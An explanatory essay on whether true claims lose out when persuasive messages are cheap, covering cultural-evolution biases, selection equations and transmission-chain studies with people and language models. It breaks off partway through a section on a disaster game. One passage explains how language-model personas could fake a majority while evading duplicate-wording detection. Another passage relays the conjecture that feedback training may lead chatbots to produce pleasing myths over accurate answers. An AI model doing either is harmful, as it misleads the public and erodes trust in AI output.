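# Does truth lose when persuasive messages can be generated cheaply and at scale?

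## What it means for true and false claims to compete

People learn most of what they believe from others, but have time for only a small part of what others say. Claims therefore compete for attention. They also compete for belief, because someone who accepts one account of an event usually rejects the rival account. Philosophers and legal scholars have long asked whether true claims have any advantage in this competition. The question matters more now because generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech on request) makes persuasive messages nearly free to create and lets a sender try many versions and keep whichever works best.

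The field of cultural evolution has useful terms for describing this competition. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an environmental scientist, developed many of them in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which adapted the mathematics of population genetics to the things people learn from each other. "Culture" here means any information that people acquire socially and that can affect their behaviour, such as a recipe, a rumour or a belief about vaccines. It changes through variation (different versions exist), transmission (people pass versions on, often imperfectly) and selection (people adopt some versions more often than others, so those become more common, whether or not they are better). For example, when a rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail, one customer may say that the bank has lost money and another that the directors have fled. Listeners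 drop some details, muddle others, and retell the version with the fleeing directors more often, until it is the only one in town.

The reasons for that difference fall into two groups, those in the message and those in its surroundings. A hammer may spread because it works well, or a story because it grabs attention (Acerbi 2023, *Digital Culture*), and researchers call this content bias. But a poor hammer can also spread through heavy advertising, and a dull story can spread because a celebrity tells it. Copying people whom others respect is called prestige bias, and copying the majority more often than its numbers alone would predict is called conformity bias. In the online tutorial *Model 3*, Alex Mesoudi complains of the field's "confusing array of terminology" and notes that some writers use "cultural selection" for both groups. The term has that wide sense here.

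### When truth affects what spreads

People pass on claims that they notice, remember, believe and feel like repeating. Whether a claim is true affects its spread only by making people more or less likely to do one of these things. The size of that effect depends largely on what happens to people who act on the claim.

Competition favours true claims in a field such as boat-building, where mistakes can be fatal. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) gives the example of the Polynesian explorers who crossed the Pacific in search of uninhabited islands. Crews with better boats or better navigation more often survived to teach what they knew. Bad designs were lost with their crews, whether or not anyone understood what was wrong with them. Learners can also try two methods and keep the one that works better. But Richerson and colleagues add that when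 results are hard to judge, people fall back on rules of thumb, such as doing what most neighbours do or taking an expert's advice. The results of believing many political and historical claims are hard to judge. Someone who is wrong about the causes of a distant war suffers almost no consequences and may never discover the mistake.

Medicine lies somewhere in between, and everyday use can be a weak test of a remedy. In *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) modelled remedies that sick people pick up by watching other sick people. Observers copy at a fixed rate, without judging whether the remedy works, and users drop a remedy sooner the longer it leaves them ill. In many runs of the model, good remedies lose to worse ones because a patient who stays ill keeps displaying the remedy to others. With the model's standard settings, a sick person converts others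 at a rate of 12 a year and an illness lasts two months on average. Leaving aside deaths and users who give up, a useless remedy therefore gains about two converts per illness, and a remedy that halves the illness gains one. Effective remedies do better when users abandon failures quickly, when people keep recommending a cure after they recover, or when the illness keeps coming back. This is a model, not a survey of real remedies, but it shows that testing in use can favour the wrong answer.

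Use tests a claim well only if users can tell what worked and if failures get reported too. Diet reviews show how the second condition can fail. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials of the diet. At about six months, 93 per cent of reviewers who gave figures reported losing 10 kilograms or more, compared with 27 per cent of participants in the trial with individual data. The researchers' explanation is that people who do well on a diet are keener to write about it. Faked reviews seem a less likely cause, because they should cluster around new editions, and the distortion appeared in each tenth of the sample from 1996 to 2012. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the reviewers and the trial participants were different sorts of people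 (the trial enrolled only overweight and obese premenopausal women), but it is far too large to dismiss.

### The marketplace of ideas

In a much more hopeful tradition, open argument tests whether claims are true. John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* (1644) against the licensing of books before publication. He urged that Truth and Falsehood be left to grapple: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open ..." Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described this contest as a market in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). According to the National Constitution Center's summary of the case, the defendants had received twenty-year sentences under the Sedition Act of 1918, and the majority of the Supreme Court upheld their convictions. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Lawyers now call this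 argument the marketplace of ideas.

It makes more sense to read Holmes as saying that open competition is the best check available to fallible people than as defining truth by acceptance. He did call the arrangement an experiment, and how often the check works is a factual question. If acceptance defined truth, truth would win every contest by definition and there would be nothing to investigate.

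John Stuart Mill, usually counted among the optimists, was the most guarded of the three. In *On Liberty* (1859) he estimated that on any matter not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge it. He thought human opinion is nonetheless fairly sane because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, but only if someone presents them with the relevant facts and arguments. He also dismissed as a "pleasant falsehood" the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Mill wrote that "men are not more zealous for truth than they often are for error." He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that even if persecutors stamp it out several times, someone will sooner or later rediscover it in a kinder period.

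The hope that truth will win in open debate depends on several conditions besides the absence of censorship. People have to encounter both sides and have the time and will to compare them. Experience has to expose errors at least occasionally. The argument also assumes that neither side can win by sheer volume, which was a safer assumption when every pamphlet needed a printer. If these conditions fail, the reason for expecting truth to win is gone. That alone would not justify censorship, because free speech has other justifications, several of which Mill gives.

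### A selection equation

A little algebra makes the disagreement precise. Let p be the share of true claims among all the claims in circulation. Let w_T be the average number of copies that each true claim leaves in the next round of retelling, and w_F the same number for false claims. The share of true claims in the next round is then

p′ = p·w_T / (p·w_T + (1 − p)·w_F)

The numerator counts the copies of true claims, and the denominator counts all copies. Each round multiplies the odds of true to false, p/(1 − p), by w_T/w_F, so only the ratio of the two rates matters. In these terms, Milton hoped that w_T exceeds w_F whenever debate is open. The truth advantage is the part of that excess that is due to the claims being true.

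Suppose that 80 per cent of claims start out true and that false ones spread 10 per cent faster, so that w_T = 1 and w_F = 1.1. After one round the true share is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.22), or 78.4 per cent, a change that few people would notice. But the effect compounds, and the share falls to 61 per cent after ten rounds, 37 per cent after twenty and 3 per cent after fifty. The same arithmetic favours true claims if they spread faster. In the tutorial *Model 4*, Mesoudi derives an equation of this form for a trait with a 10 per cent advantage that starts with 1 per cent of the population. The trait passes 50 per cent after about 48 generations and 99 per cent after about 96.

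Mesoudi warns that copying good traits and copying successful people can produce the same S-shaped curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell why something spread. This applies to any chart of a rumour taking off. The equation also assumes that the two rates stay fixed, but in practice they change. A refutation may arrive late, or an audience may tire of a story it has heard repeatedly. The fifty-round figure is therefore an illustration of what a constant bias would do, not a forecast.

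So far the claims in the pool only get copied. New ones also arrive, and their arrival need not be random. As Mesoudi observes in *Model 2*, people can direct new cultural variants at a goal, which genetic mutation almost never does. A propagandist is an obvious example. Suppose that after each round newly made false claims replace a fraction m of the pool:

p′ = (1 − m)·p·w_T / (p·w_T + (1 − p)·w_F)

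If true claims have the advantage, with w_T = 1.1 and w_F = 1, they take over completely when there is no inflow of false claims. With the inflow, their share settles at 1 − m·w_T/(w_T − w_F), which is 78 per cent of the pool when the inflow is 2 per cent a round and 45 per cent when it is 5 per cent. Above about 9 per cent, the true share falls to zero, even if each true claim still outspreads each false one, as Milton hoped. Mill's point about rediscovery adds an inflow of true claims, so the true share cannot fall to zero if people keep finding things out.

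### Where machines enter

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI systems now take part in the variation, transmission and selection of culture. They add variation by producing new material at a scale no person can match. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Chatbots transmit what they absorbed from human writing, which may preserve documented knowledge more faithfully than word of mouth but also carries over human biases, including the pull towards negative and threatening information. Ranking systems on social platforms select what people see, often to hold their attention.

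In the equation, generating new claims changes the inflow, while retelling and ranking change the w's. None of these changes necessarily favours falsehood. For example, the quality of professional Go players' decisions barely improved from 1950 until AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and then it rose sharply. Players adopted some of the machine's ideas and developed new ones of their own. Go resembles boat-building, though, because players who make bad moves lose games.

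Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This can make a model more honest if the judges notice and reward honesty. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that it could also produce "highly believable myths", stories that suit human intuition whether or not they are accurate. They offer this as a tentative conjecture in an article that proposes a framework and does not measure the effect. They do identify what to look for, which is whether the people or systems choosing between answers can tell true ones from pleasing ones.

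### Four ways of losing

"Truth is losing" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The first is share of output, the fraction of all claims produced by people and machines that are false. Cheap generation changes this measure most directly, but it is perhaps the least important of the four, since most output reaches hardly anyone. For example, spammers send vast quantities of email, and filters keep most of it out of sight.

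Share of exposure measures what people see or hear. Acerbi cites studies from 2019 to 2021 in which misinformation made up between 0.15 and 5 per cent of the information circulating on social media. These figures are low, but they predate the public release of ChatGPT, so they are better as a baseline than as a description of the present.

How widely a claim is believed also differs from how widely it is seen or shared. Acerbi points out that people share dubious stories to signal their political side, to amuse friends, or to say that the story is false, and that much political misinformation reaches people who already agree with it. Experiments in the field also find that people take too little notice of what others tell them, even when it would help them. This stubbornness protects against false claims but also blocks true ones. Seeing only accurate claims doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs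 either. Even if every review of the Atkins diet were honest, someone who read them all would still expect to lose far more weight than the typical dieter does.

The last is influence on decisions, such as votes, purchases, verdicts and treatments. A false belief may do little harm unless someone acts on it, but even a single minister acting on one at the wrong moment may do a great deal. Effects on decisions are the hardest to measure. De Barra and colleagues went some way towards measuring them by asking people to choose between two diets. Participants tended to prefer the diet with ordinary Amazon reviews to the one whose reviews the researchers had selected and edited to match realistic results. The choice was hypothetical, so the experiment recorded only what people said they would do.

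### Structural disadvantage

A side can also lose for reasons that have little to do with truth. The side making false claims may have bought the new software first, or had more money. A disadvantage is structural if it persists when both sides have the same tools.

In the inflow example, truth spread 10 per cent faster but only the false side added new claims, at 5 per cent of the pool each round, and the true share settled at 45 per cent. If the true side also adds 5 per cent a round, its share settles at about 68 per cent. That deficit came from unequal access to the tool, and sharing the tool removed it. If false claims spread 10 per cent faster instead, the true share settles at about 32 per cent even with equal inflows. This disadvantage is structural, because giving both sides better generators does not change the ratio of the w's.

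People with the same tools may still add true and false claims at different rates, because someone has to find out whether a true claim is true, while an inventor of false ones can skip that step. If new false claims made up 8 per cent of the total each round and new true ones only 2 per cent, true claims would settle at about 41 per cent of the total despite spreading 10 per cent faster. True claims can therefore be at a structural disadvantage in the effort needed to make them or in the rate at which they spread, and a large enough advantage in spread can outweigh a handicap in effort.

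## Why some messages are noticed, remembered and passed on

Researchers have studied how a claim's content affects its spread mainly by asking people to retell stories and counting which details survive. People tend to keep details about danger, bad news and other people's private lives, among other things, but they don't favour details for being false. This content bias therefore puts true claims at a disadvantage only if false claims contain more of what people favour.

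### A story passed from person to person

Researchers usually study this with a transmission chain, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person reads only that retelling, and so on. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran 360 chains of three participants each in the UK. One story described an outbreak of disease at a fictional hospital. Half of the chains for this story began with a version that blamed contaminated faeces in the hospital's toilets, and the other half began with a version in which the disease could spread when one person touched another. The rest of the text was identical, so the disgusting detail should account for any difference in what survived the retellings. Two more stories tested negative content and threats in the same way.

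Participants read the text, moved to a new screen and rewrote it as if for a friend. Coders then checked each retelling for nine to eleven pieces of information, such as the name of the hospital and the number of cases. Every chain lost information, but people kept more of the negative and threatening stories than of their neutral versions. They kept no more of the disgusting story than of its neutral version.

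These scores cover the whole story, on the assumption that one gripping detail helps people remember the rest. When Acerbi counted only the detail that differed, the negative detail still had an advantage, but the disgusting detail gained one and the threatening detail lost its advantage. Two of the three results therefore depend on the scoring method. The experiment also tested each bias with only one story, and the negative story differed more from its neutral version than the other two did from theirs. The experiment is good evidence that content matters, but not of which bias is strongest.

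### The favoured content

The evidence is most consistent for negative content. Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, had 92 chains of four people pass along a story about a girl flying to Australia. Bad events, such as sitting next to someone with a nasty cold, were more likely to survive retelling than good ones, such as a move to business class. The story also had ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be a kindness or a theft. People increasingly turned these into bad events as the story went down the chain. The researchers had expected anxious people to do this more, but making participants anxious had no such effect.

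Negativity affects belief as well as memory. *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (Acerbi, 2019) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to believe that 60 per cent of plaintiffs lose at trial than that 40 per cent win, although the two statements are equivalent.

In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the Australia experiment, Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if participants had thought the story was true. Trouble makes a better plot, but people will listen to a dull story if it really happened. This objection is weaker against experiments on real risks. In the same discussion, James Winters pointed out that Moussaïd and colleagues had found that negative statements about risk travelled further along chains than positive ones, although some participants played up the benefits instead. Pacific Standard's *News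 on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* describes similar chains run by Jagiello and Hills, who suggest that people near the end may have disregarded the positive side of balanced information.

Some researchers think the underlying preference is for threats, not bad news in general. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, people would rather pass on a warning of danger than other bad news, even when the danger is extremely unlikely. They would also rather hear one. The standard evolutionary explanation is that ignoring a real danger does more harm than heeding a false alarm. If people barely discount a warning for being improbable, an invented danger can spread almost as easily as a real one.

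The evidence on disgust is mixed. The hospital story gained little from it, but Acerbi's 2019 article cites earlier work in which the more disgusting urban legends did better online. The evidence for social information is stronger. In one well-known experiment, people passed on the story of a student's affair with a professor better than the news that the student had overslept and missed a lecture. Mildly counterintuitive details also seem to help, such as a god who can read minds but still gets jealous. They are memorable, yet ordinary enough for listeners to follow the story. A study of the Grimm brothers' folktales found that the successful ones, such as *Cinderella*, tend to have two or three such details, while the forgotten ones have anywhere from none to many.

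Retelling can also turn true claims into false ones without anyone lying. If the man at the airport was in fact helping the old woman, a vague but accurate report ends as a false accusation. Even if each retelling makes only one accurate story in fifty false, about a third of the stories that began accurate will be false after twenty retellings. In the selection equation, these errors add to the inflow of false claims.

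### When language models do the retelling

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) replaced the people with a chatbot. They took material from five human experiments, including the flight to Australia, and asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT-3 to shorten it, allowing it to leave things out. The model then shortened its own summary twice more, and they ran five such chains per experiment. The summaries kept much the same content as people had: negative events, social information, threats, details that fit gender stereotypes, and biological oddities such as hairs that turn into spiders. Like people, the model also mostly turned ambiguous events into negative ones.

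The biases varied greatly in size. One text was a product report on a running shoe whose straps could sprain an ankle and whose fabric might smell. Threats like the sprained ankle survived an estimated 52 percentage points more often than other statements, while the gap for stereotypes was about 6 points. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the human writing in the training data. However, each experiment used only five chains, and most of the change came in the first step, so the study largely measured the effect of a single summary.

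Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) got different results with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. In *Lost Before Translation*, they ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text, telling the model at every step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. To test emotion, they wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job. After 100 steps, an AI judge still classed 96 per cent of the anxious posts as anxious and 94 per cent of the angry ones as angry, but only 4 per cent of the disgusted ones as disgusted. The negative posts had also become milder. When the researchers then asked the model to pass the text to a human reader, only 27 per cent of the anxious posts were still anxious, and most of the rest had become hopeful.

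So the 2023 chains favoured bad news and the 2026 chains softened it. The two studies are not directly comparable, because their instructions differed and Ghafouri and Ferrara did not make good and bad events compete within one story. Language models may not share a single bias. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game (2024)* reports that small biases can build up when models repeatedly rewrite a text, and that the result depends on the model, its size, the instructions and the starting text.

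For accuracy, the loss of qualifications probably matters more than the change in mood. Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed on a 195-word news article about library repairs that contained 26 items of information. It shrank to about 50 words and kept about nine of those items, always including the town's name. Hedges and quotations mostly disappeared within a few steps, so a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could become a flat statement that it would. *LLM as a Broken Telephone (2025)* found that longer chains of machine translation also distorted texts more, and that adding languages or models often made the distortion worse.

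Another test began with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. By the ends of the chains, all ten sounded moderately confident. This tones down exaggeration but makes weak evidence sound firmer, and readers can no longer tell a guess from an established result by its wording. Participants rated the final versions as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. AI summaries bring back the errors of retelling that a share button avoids by copying a post exactly.

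### Whether false stories fit better

Acerbi argued in 2019 that misinformation can suit human preferences more closely than true information because it isn't constrained by reality. A hoaxer can add a threat, a celebrity and a love affair to any story, while a reporter has to work with what happened. Hoaxes can become more appealing without anyone planning it, because hoax sites with dull stories get few visitors and disappear, leaving the sites with appealing stories.

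To illustrate the argument, Acerbi took ten prominent articles from each of 26 websites that Snopes or BuzzFeed had listed as publishers of hoaxes. Of these 260 articles, 49 per cent were negative in tone and only 9 per cent positive. The coding also recorded how many contained each type of favoured content:

| Content | Share of the 260 articles |
|---|---|
| Gossip and other intense social dealings | 50% |
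| Celebrities, including politicians | 48% |
| Threats | 28% |
| Sex | 17% |
| Disgust | 15% |
| Mildly counterintuitive details | 13% |

These figures fit the argument but cannot confirm it because, as Acerbi acknowledges, the study did not compare the hoaxes with true news. Most of the celebrities were politicians, who also fill ordinary newspapers. Only 19 per cent of the political hoaxes, the kind that cause the most public worry, had any favoured content besides gossip and celebrities, compared with 57 per cent of the non-political hoaxes.

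The freedom to invent probably doesn't give false stories a large advantage, because enough alarming things happen that an editor can pick the worst of thousands every day. Ordinary news benefits from being negative too. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news*, Joe Watson explains that people share negative news articles on social media even though doing so might make them seem gloomy. True claims are at their greatest disadvantage in disputes over specific questions with reassuring answers. Someone who wants to publish something frightening about a particular safe vaccine, for example, has to make it up.

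Hoaxers also have to make their stories plausible. Only about 5 per cent of the hoax articles involved anything supernatural in the ordinary sense, and Acerbi suggests that sites may limit stories about aliens and Bigfoot to stay believable. A shocking story about a famous person is easy to debunk. Some messages also have to be useful. People who pass on directions during a flood want clear instructions that work, and the first person to follow invented ones will find that they don't.

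Acerbi has since become more doubtful that the difference is large. In *The cultural ecology of social media*, Acerbi (2026) still accepts that false content is freer in theory, and cites research on US television broadcasters in which inaccuracy was associated with a stronger negative slant. But Acerbi thinks reliable and unreliable outlets probably differ too little in content to be told apart that way, because both compete for attention. The most likely reading of this evidence is that false stories have a real but modest advantage in content.

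### Sharing without remembering

In transmission chains, as in conversation, people have to remember a story to repeat it, whereas online they can share it by pressing a button. Acerbi's 2022 study therefore included a second experiment, in which 1,200 people read the same stories and said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site such as Reddit or with friends. Only the negative story was more likely to be shared than its neutral version. Including a threat no longer helped, and the disgusting detail made anonymous sharing slightly less likely. Overall, people agreed to share only 27 per cent of the time anonymously and 18 per cent of the time with friends. These were stated intentions about invented stories, but they suggest that content biases may be weaker online than in conversation, where memory plays a larger part.

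People also read things they would not want to be seen sharing. A study of the BBC website found that readers clicked most on stories about accidents and disasters, but shared most from the sections on social welfare and on science and technology.

Manon Berriche and Sacha Altay found a similar gap in 2020 on Santé + Mag, a French Facebook page notorious for health misinformation. They coded 500 posts, which had drawn about 6.5 million likes, comments and shares in three weeks. Sexual content did badly, and threats and disgust made no clear difference. The most successful posts were greetings and declarations of affection that contained no information, such as a good-morning message with a picture of coffee, and they drew about two-thirds of all interactions. In a commentary for Cognition and Culture, Altay explains that sexual content grabs attention but is inappropriate to share publicly,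 while a post about loving one's mother makes the sharer look warm.

Health misinformation made up 28 per cent of the posts on the page but drew only about 14 per cent of the interactions. The apparent penalty for falsehood disappeared once Berriche and Altay took the posts' other features into account. The false health posts did badly mostly because they were competing with greetings, as accurate health advice would have been. Berriche and Altay studied a single page and counted visible reactions, so their results can't show how many people read the sexual posts without reacting or believed the false ones.

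### What senders want

Findings like these led Acerbi to revise the theory. Most researchers in cultural evolution study what appeals to the people who receive a message. In the 2026 article, Acerbi argues that a message's success also depends on what people gain by posting it, such as a good reputation, allies, a clear identity or the pleasure of joining in. Someone may share a warning because warnings attract attention, but also because sharing one makes the sender look alert and competent. Similarly, academic papers by women get less attention on social media, which could reflect audience bias, differences in self-promotion, or both. Women promote their own papers much less often than men do, even when researchers allow for status and productivity.

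If senders' goals matter, different communities should favour different content. Political groups on X reward moral outrage and partisan loyalty, but a study of archaeologists on the same platform found that good news and professional achievements did better than confrontation. Readers of the *New York Times* tended to email each other uplifting stories. This variety would also explain why researchers struggle to predict what will go viral. In studies that report the figure, content typically accounts for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in engagement.

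The weakness of this account is that, with enough goals and communities, it can explain almost any result afterwards. It becomes testable when researchers say in advance what a given group will reward. Acerbi suggests comparing people who earn money from their posts with people who don't. *Digital media and cultural evolution* (Acerbi, 2026) reports work in progress on whether the content that draws engagement varies across communities.

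If the account is right, w_T/w_F varies across the internet. Academics who post about their own field have a strong incentive to be accurate, because colleagues can spot a mistake and will remember it. Members of a partisan group may gain more from an exaggerated attack on their opponents than from a fair one. The same false claim about a drug could therefore spread widely among people who share it to show whose side they are on, but not among pharmacists.

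## Copying prestigious people and majorities

People who can't check a claim themselves often judge it by who says it and how many others agree. Both cues usually help, because skilled people and large groups are right more often than a random stranger. But anyone who can fake these cues can spread a claim without any evidence for it.

### Why people copy the respected

The standard account of prestige bias comes from *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White. A young hunter learns more by copying the best hunter in the camp than by copying someone at random. Learners therefore compete for the best hunter's company and offer praise, favours and attention in return. Newcomers who can't yet tell good hunting from bad can still see who gets this treatment, and they copy that person. Henrich and Gil-White separate prestige from dominance,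 which people gain by force or threats and which makes others avoid them.

Learners rarely know which of a successful person's habits produced the success, so they copy many of them. A young hunter who copies a skilled one may learn a better way to make arrows along with a useless prayer. For the same reason, a tennis champion's endorsement can help sell watches, and an actor's opinion of a vaccine may reach more people than an immunologist's.

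Deference is also second-hand evidence. The newcomer trusts the crowd around the hunter, but some of that crowd may have joined only because others were there. In a small camp, people soon notice if the admired hunter keeps coming home with nothing, but a follower count on a social platform doesn't show why people followed. Bentley, Horne and colleagues argue in *Cultural Evolution, Disinformation, and Social Division* that varied expertise is useful when people can see what it is based on, but divides them when conformity overrides that transparency.

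A simple model shows how much power this gives to a few speakers. Suppose that in each round a fraction q of listeners drop their own view and adopt that of a prestigious speaker picked at random. If a share s of those speakers hold the true claim, its share p among listeners becomes

p′ = (1 − q)·p + q·s

Whatever listeners believed at first, the share of them who accept a claim moves towards s, the share of experts who accept it. If all ten experts on a subject accept a true claim, the whole audience eventually accepts it too. If five fake experts then join them and deny it, acceptance settles at 67 per cent, whether the audience is a thousand people or a hundred million. The effect is smaller in reality, because real listeners have other sources and can sometimes spot a fake. But the model explains why faking prestige is attractive, since the number of fake experts needed to sway an audience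 depends on the number of real experts, not on the size of the audience.

### Why people copy the majority

Suppose fifteen neighbours judge a question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Someone who copies one at random is right 60 per cent of the time, and someone who follows the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. The benefit reverses if the neighbours are more often wrong than right. If each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 21 per cent of the time. The benefit disappears if all fifteen heard the answer on the same radio programme, because their answers then provide only one independent judgement.

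In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission* (1998), Henrich and Robert Boyd simulated how a tendency to conform might evolve. They found that natural selection favours it under a wide range of conditions. Over time, trial and error makes the better behaviour common in each place, so a migrant who copies the majority will usually do well. Conforming works badly just after conditions change, when the common behaviour is out of date and few people have found the better one.

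Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book gives the usual equation for this bias. Imagine that each learner meets three people at random. If two of the three hold a claim, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3, while a conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one holds it, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. Both kinds of learner follow a unanimous group. D measures the strength of the bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (always side with the majority). Adding up the cases gives the share of people who hold the claim in the next round:

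p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor, 2p − 1, is negative when fewer than half of people hold the claim and positive when more than half do. If D is 0.5, a claim that 10 per cent of people hold falls to 6.4 per cent after one round, 3.8 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after five. A claim that 60 per cent hold rises to 62.4 per cent after one round.

This equation has no term for whether a claim is true. Conformity suppresses rare claims, and every new claim starts out rare, so it suppresses new discoveries as well as new errors. This probably does more good than harm when most new claims are wrong. But Mill hoped that someone would always rediscover a lost truth, and a newly rediscovered truth is also rare, so conformity suppresses it just as it would a new hoax.

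A rare true claim needs a large advantage to overcome conformity. Each round, conformity multiplies the claim's share by about 1 − D, where D is the strength of conformity, so the claim grows only if it spreads more than 1/(1 − D) times as fast as its rival. A true claim that spreads 10 per cent faster fails once D exceeds about 0.09. If D is 0.5, it has to spread more than twice as fast. Rare truths have a better chance in a small group whose members mostly talk to each other, such as the specialists in a field, because they can become the majority view there before reaching the wider public.

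### Counterfeit majorities

When people conform, they follow the majority they see, and fake accounts can change it. Suppose a share p of the real speakers in a discussion support a claim, with p below one half, and every fake account supports it too. The claim appears to have half the voices when there are (1 − 2p) times as many fake accounts as real speakers. For example, if 2 of the 20 people in a thread support the claim, then p is 0.1 and it takes 16 fake accounts to bring each side to 18 voices.

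This example is only an illustration, but it implies that closely contested questions take the fewest fakes to tip. If 9 of the 20 people already hold the claim, two fakes are enough to create an even split. Larger discussions take more. If the same 10 per cent of a million people held the claim, faking an even split would take 800,000 accounts. But people judge what others think from the few dozen comments in front of them.

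If everyone in the first thread then formed a new opinion by copying what they saw, real support would rise from 10 to 50 per cent in one round. Without the fakes, and with D at 0.5, support would fall to 6.4 per cent. With a seventeenth fake, conformity would begin to favour the claim.

A crude way to make a claim look popular is to post it many times in nearly the same words, which is easy to spot. In October 2026, during the campaign for the US midterm elections, a false story about a hospital and James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, spread on the social platform X. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) describes an analysis that found 605 copied or near-identical posts repeating the story, but no independent proof of coordination. Partisans often paste each other's words without anyone organising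 them, and readers can't easily tell their posts from those of accounts controlled by a single group.

Investigators can search for identical wording across posts. A language model can remove that clue by writing each post differently and giving each account its own job, home town and habits of speech. A real majority is informative when its members are independent witnesses, and a network of these AI personas could appear to be just that. The personas are also easy to replace, because an invented person has no reputation to lose.

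### How strong the biases are

The effect of a fake majority depends on how readily people copy others, and one detailed laboratory study suggests that they are rather stubborn. *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (Fay, Tamariz and colleagues, 2014) analysed a drawing game like Pictionary. Four groups of eight people played in changing pairs, drawing 16 concepts without using words. At first, players drew "soap opera" as a bar of soap with a musical note, a television, a shower or a heart. By the fourth change of partners, everyone in one group drew soap, a musical note or both.

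The researchers had 64 such histories, one for each concept in each group. They compared each with a model in which players might prefer their own earlier drawings or their partners' (which they called conformity bias), and might prefer a drawing for its own qualities (content bias). For 95 per cent of the histories, the best-fitting version of the model included some content bias. Players tended to keep their own drawings, the opposite of what the researchers' conformity hypothesis predicted, and switched mainly when they saw a better one.

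The statistical evidence was less decisive than that figure suggests. Random copying could account for 28 per cent of the histories. Another 23 per cent showed significant evidence of content bias only, 16 per cent only of a preference for one's own drawings or for other people's, and 14 per cent of both. The remaining 19 per cent showed a bias the researchers could not identify. Their "conformity" also differs from D in the equation above, because a player who copies one partner need not be following a majority. Players can also see at once whether a drawing works, but people can rarely check a political claim so quickly.

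Stubbornness can help a group find good ideas. In *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants* (2019), Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues simulated groups of 8, 16 and 32 players of a similar game and varied the order in which they met. Content bias made groups settle on one variant sooner, while attachment to one's own variants slowed them down. The delay keeps more variants in circulation, which gives people time to discover the best one. When subgroups stayed apart for longer, good variants spread in bursts. The players were simulated, but the results suggest that if everyone joins one conversation, the group may agree before a better answer has spread.

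### Repetition

Fake accounts also repeat claims, and repetition makes a claim feel truer even to someone who isn't considering how many people believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, true and false alike, but not for the others. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

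Repetition also helps accurate claims, so the advantage goes to whoever repeats their claim more. People spreading a lie may therefore benefit from generating many messages cheaply, even if no single message is convincing.

Sampson and Restrepo (2025), in *Competing Social Contagions with Opinion Dependent Infectivity*, built this effect into a model of two rival beliefs. Each person actively spreads one belief, spreads the other, or spreads neither. Everyone also has a private leaning x, from −1 (towards the false belief) to +1 (towards the true one). Each time someone hears a belief s, which is −1 or +1, the leaning moves a fraction c of the way towards it, even if the listener isn't convinced:

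x′ = x + c(s − x)

The leaning affects what the person accepts later. This represents confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. If c is 0.1, ten exposures to the false belief move a neutral person's leaning to about −0.65. With confirmation bias at its strongest, that person accepts the false belief almost five times as readily as the true one.

In Sampson and Restrepo's model, both beliefs may lose supporters at first while the remaining supporters keep shifting the public's leanings, until one belief suddenly revives and takes over. A population that leans towards the truth can also flip to the false belief if that belief starts with many more spreaders, but Sampson and Restrepo saw this only when the initial leaning was small. The two beliefs coexist stably only if someone intervenes from outside.

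Sampson and Restrepo represented bots by adding a steady supply of new spreaders for the false belief. The model then has two stable outcomes: either the false belief drives out the true one, or the true belief stays dominant and the false one survives in a small minority. The outcome depends on how people leaned at the start, how many were already spreading the truth and how fast the bots arrive. In the selection equation, by contrast, a given inflow of false claims leads to the same final share from almost any starting point. If Sampson and Restrepo's model is closer to reality, reaching people before a false claim does is much more useful than correcting it later. They could not find data good enough to test whether beliefs revive as the model predicts.

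### Reassurance against warning

*Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (Krishna, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a second model, based on data from an online game in which 1,240 people had to decide whether to flee a possible disaster. Each player received $2 and had 75 seconds to choose. Leaving cost $1. Players who stayed kept the full $2 if no disaster came and lost it all if one did. One player in each network knew whether a disaster would come, and players could send "Safe" or "Danger" signals to their neighbours. Players who avoided disaster earned 10 cents for each group member who made the right choice, so they had a reason to be honest.

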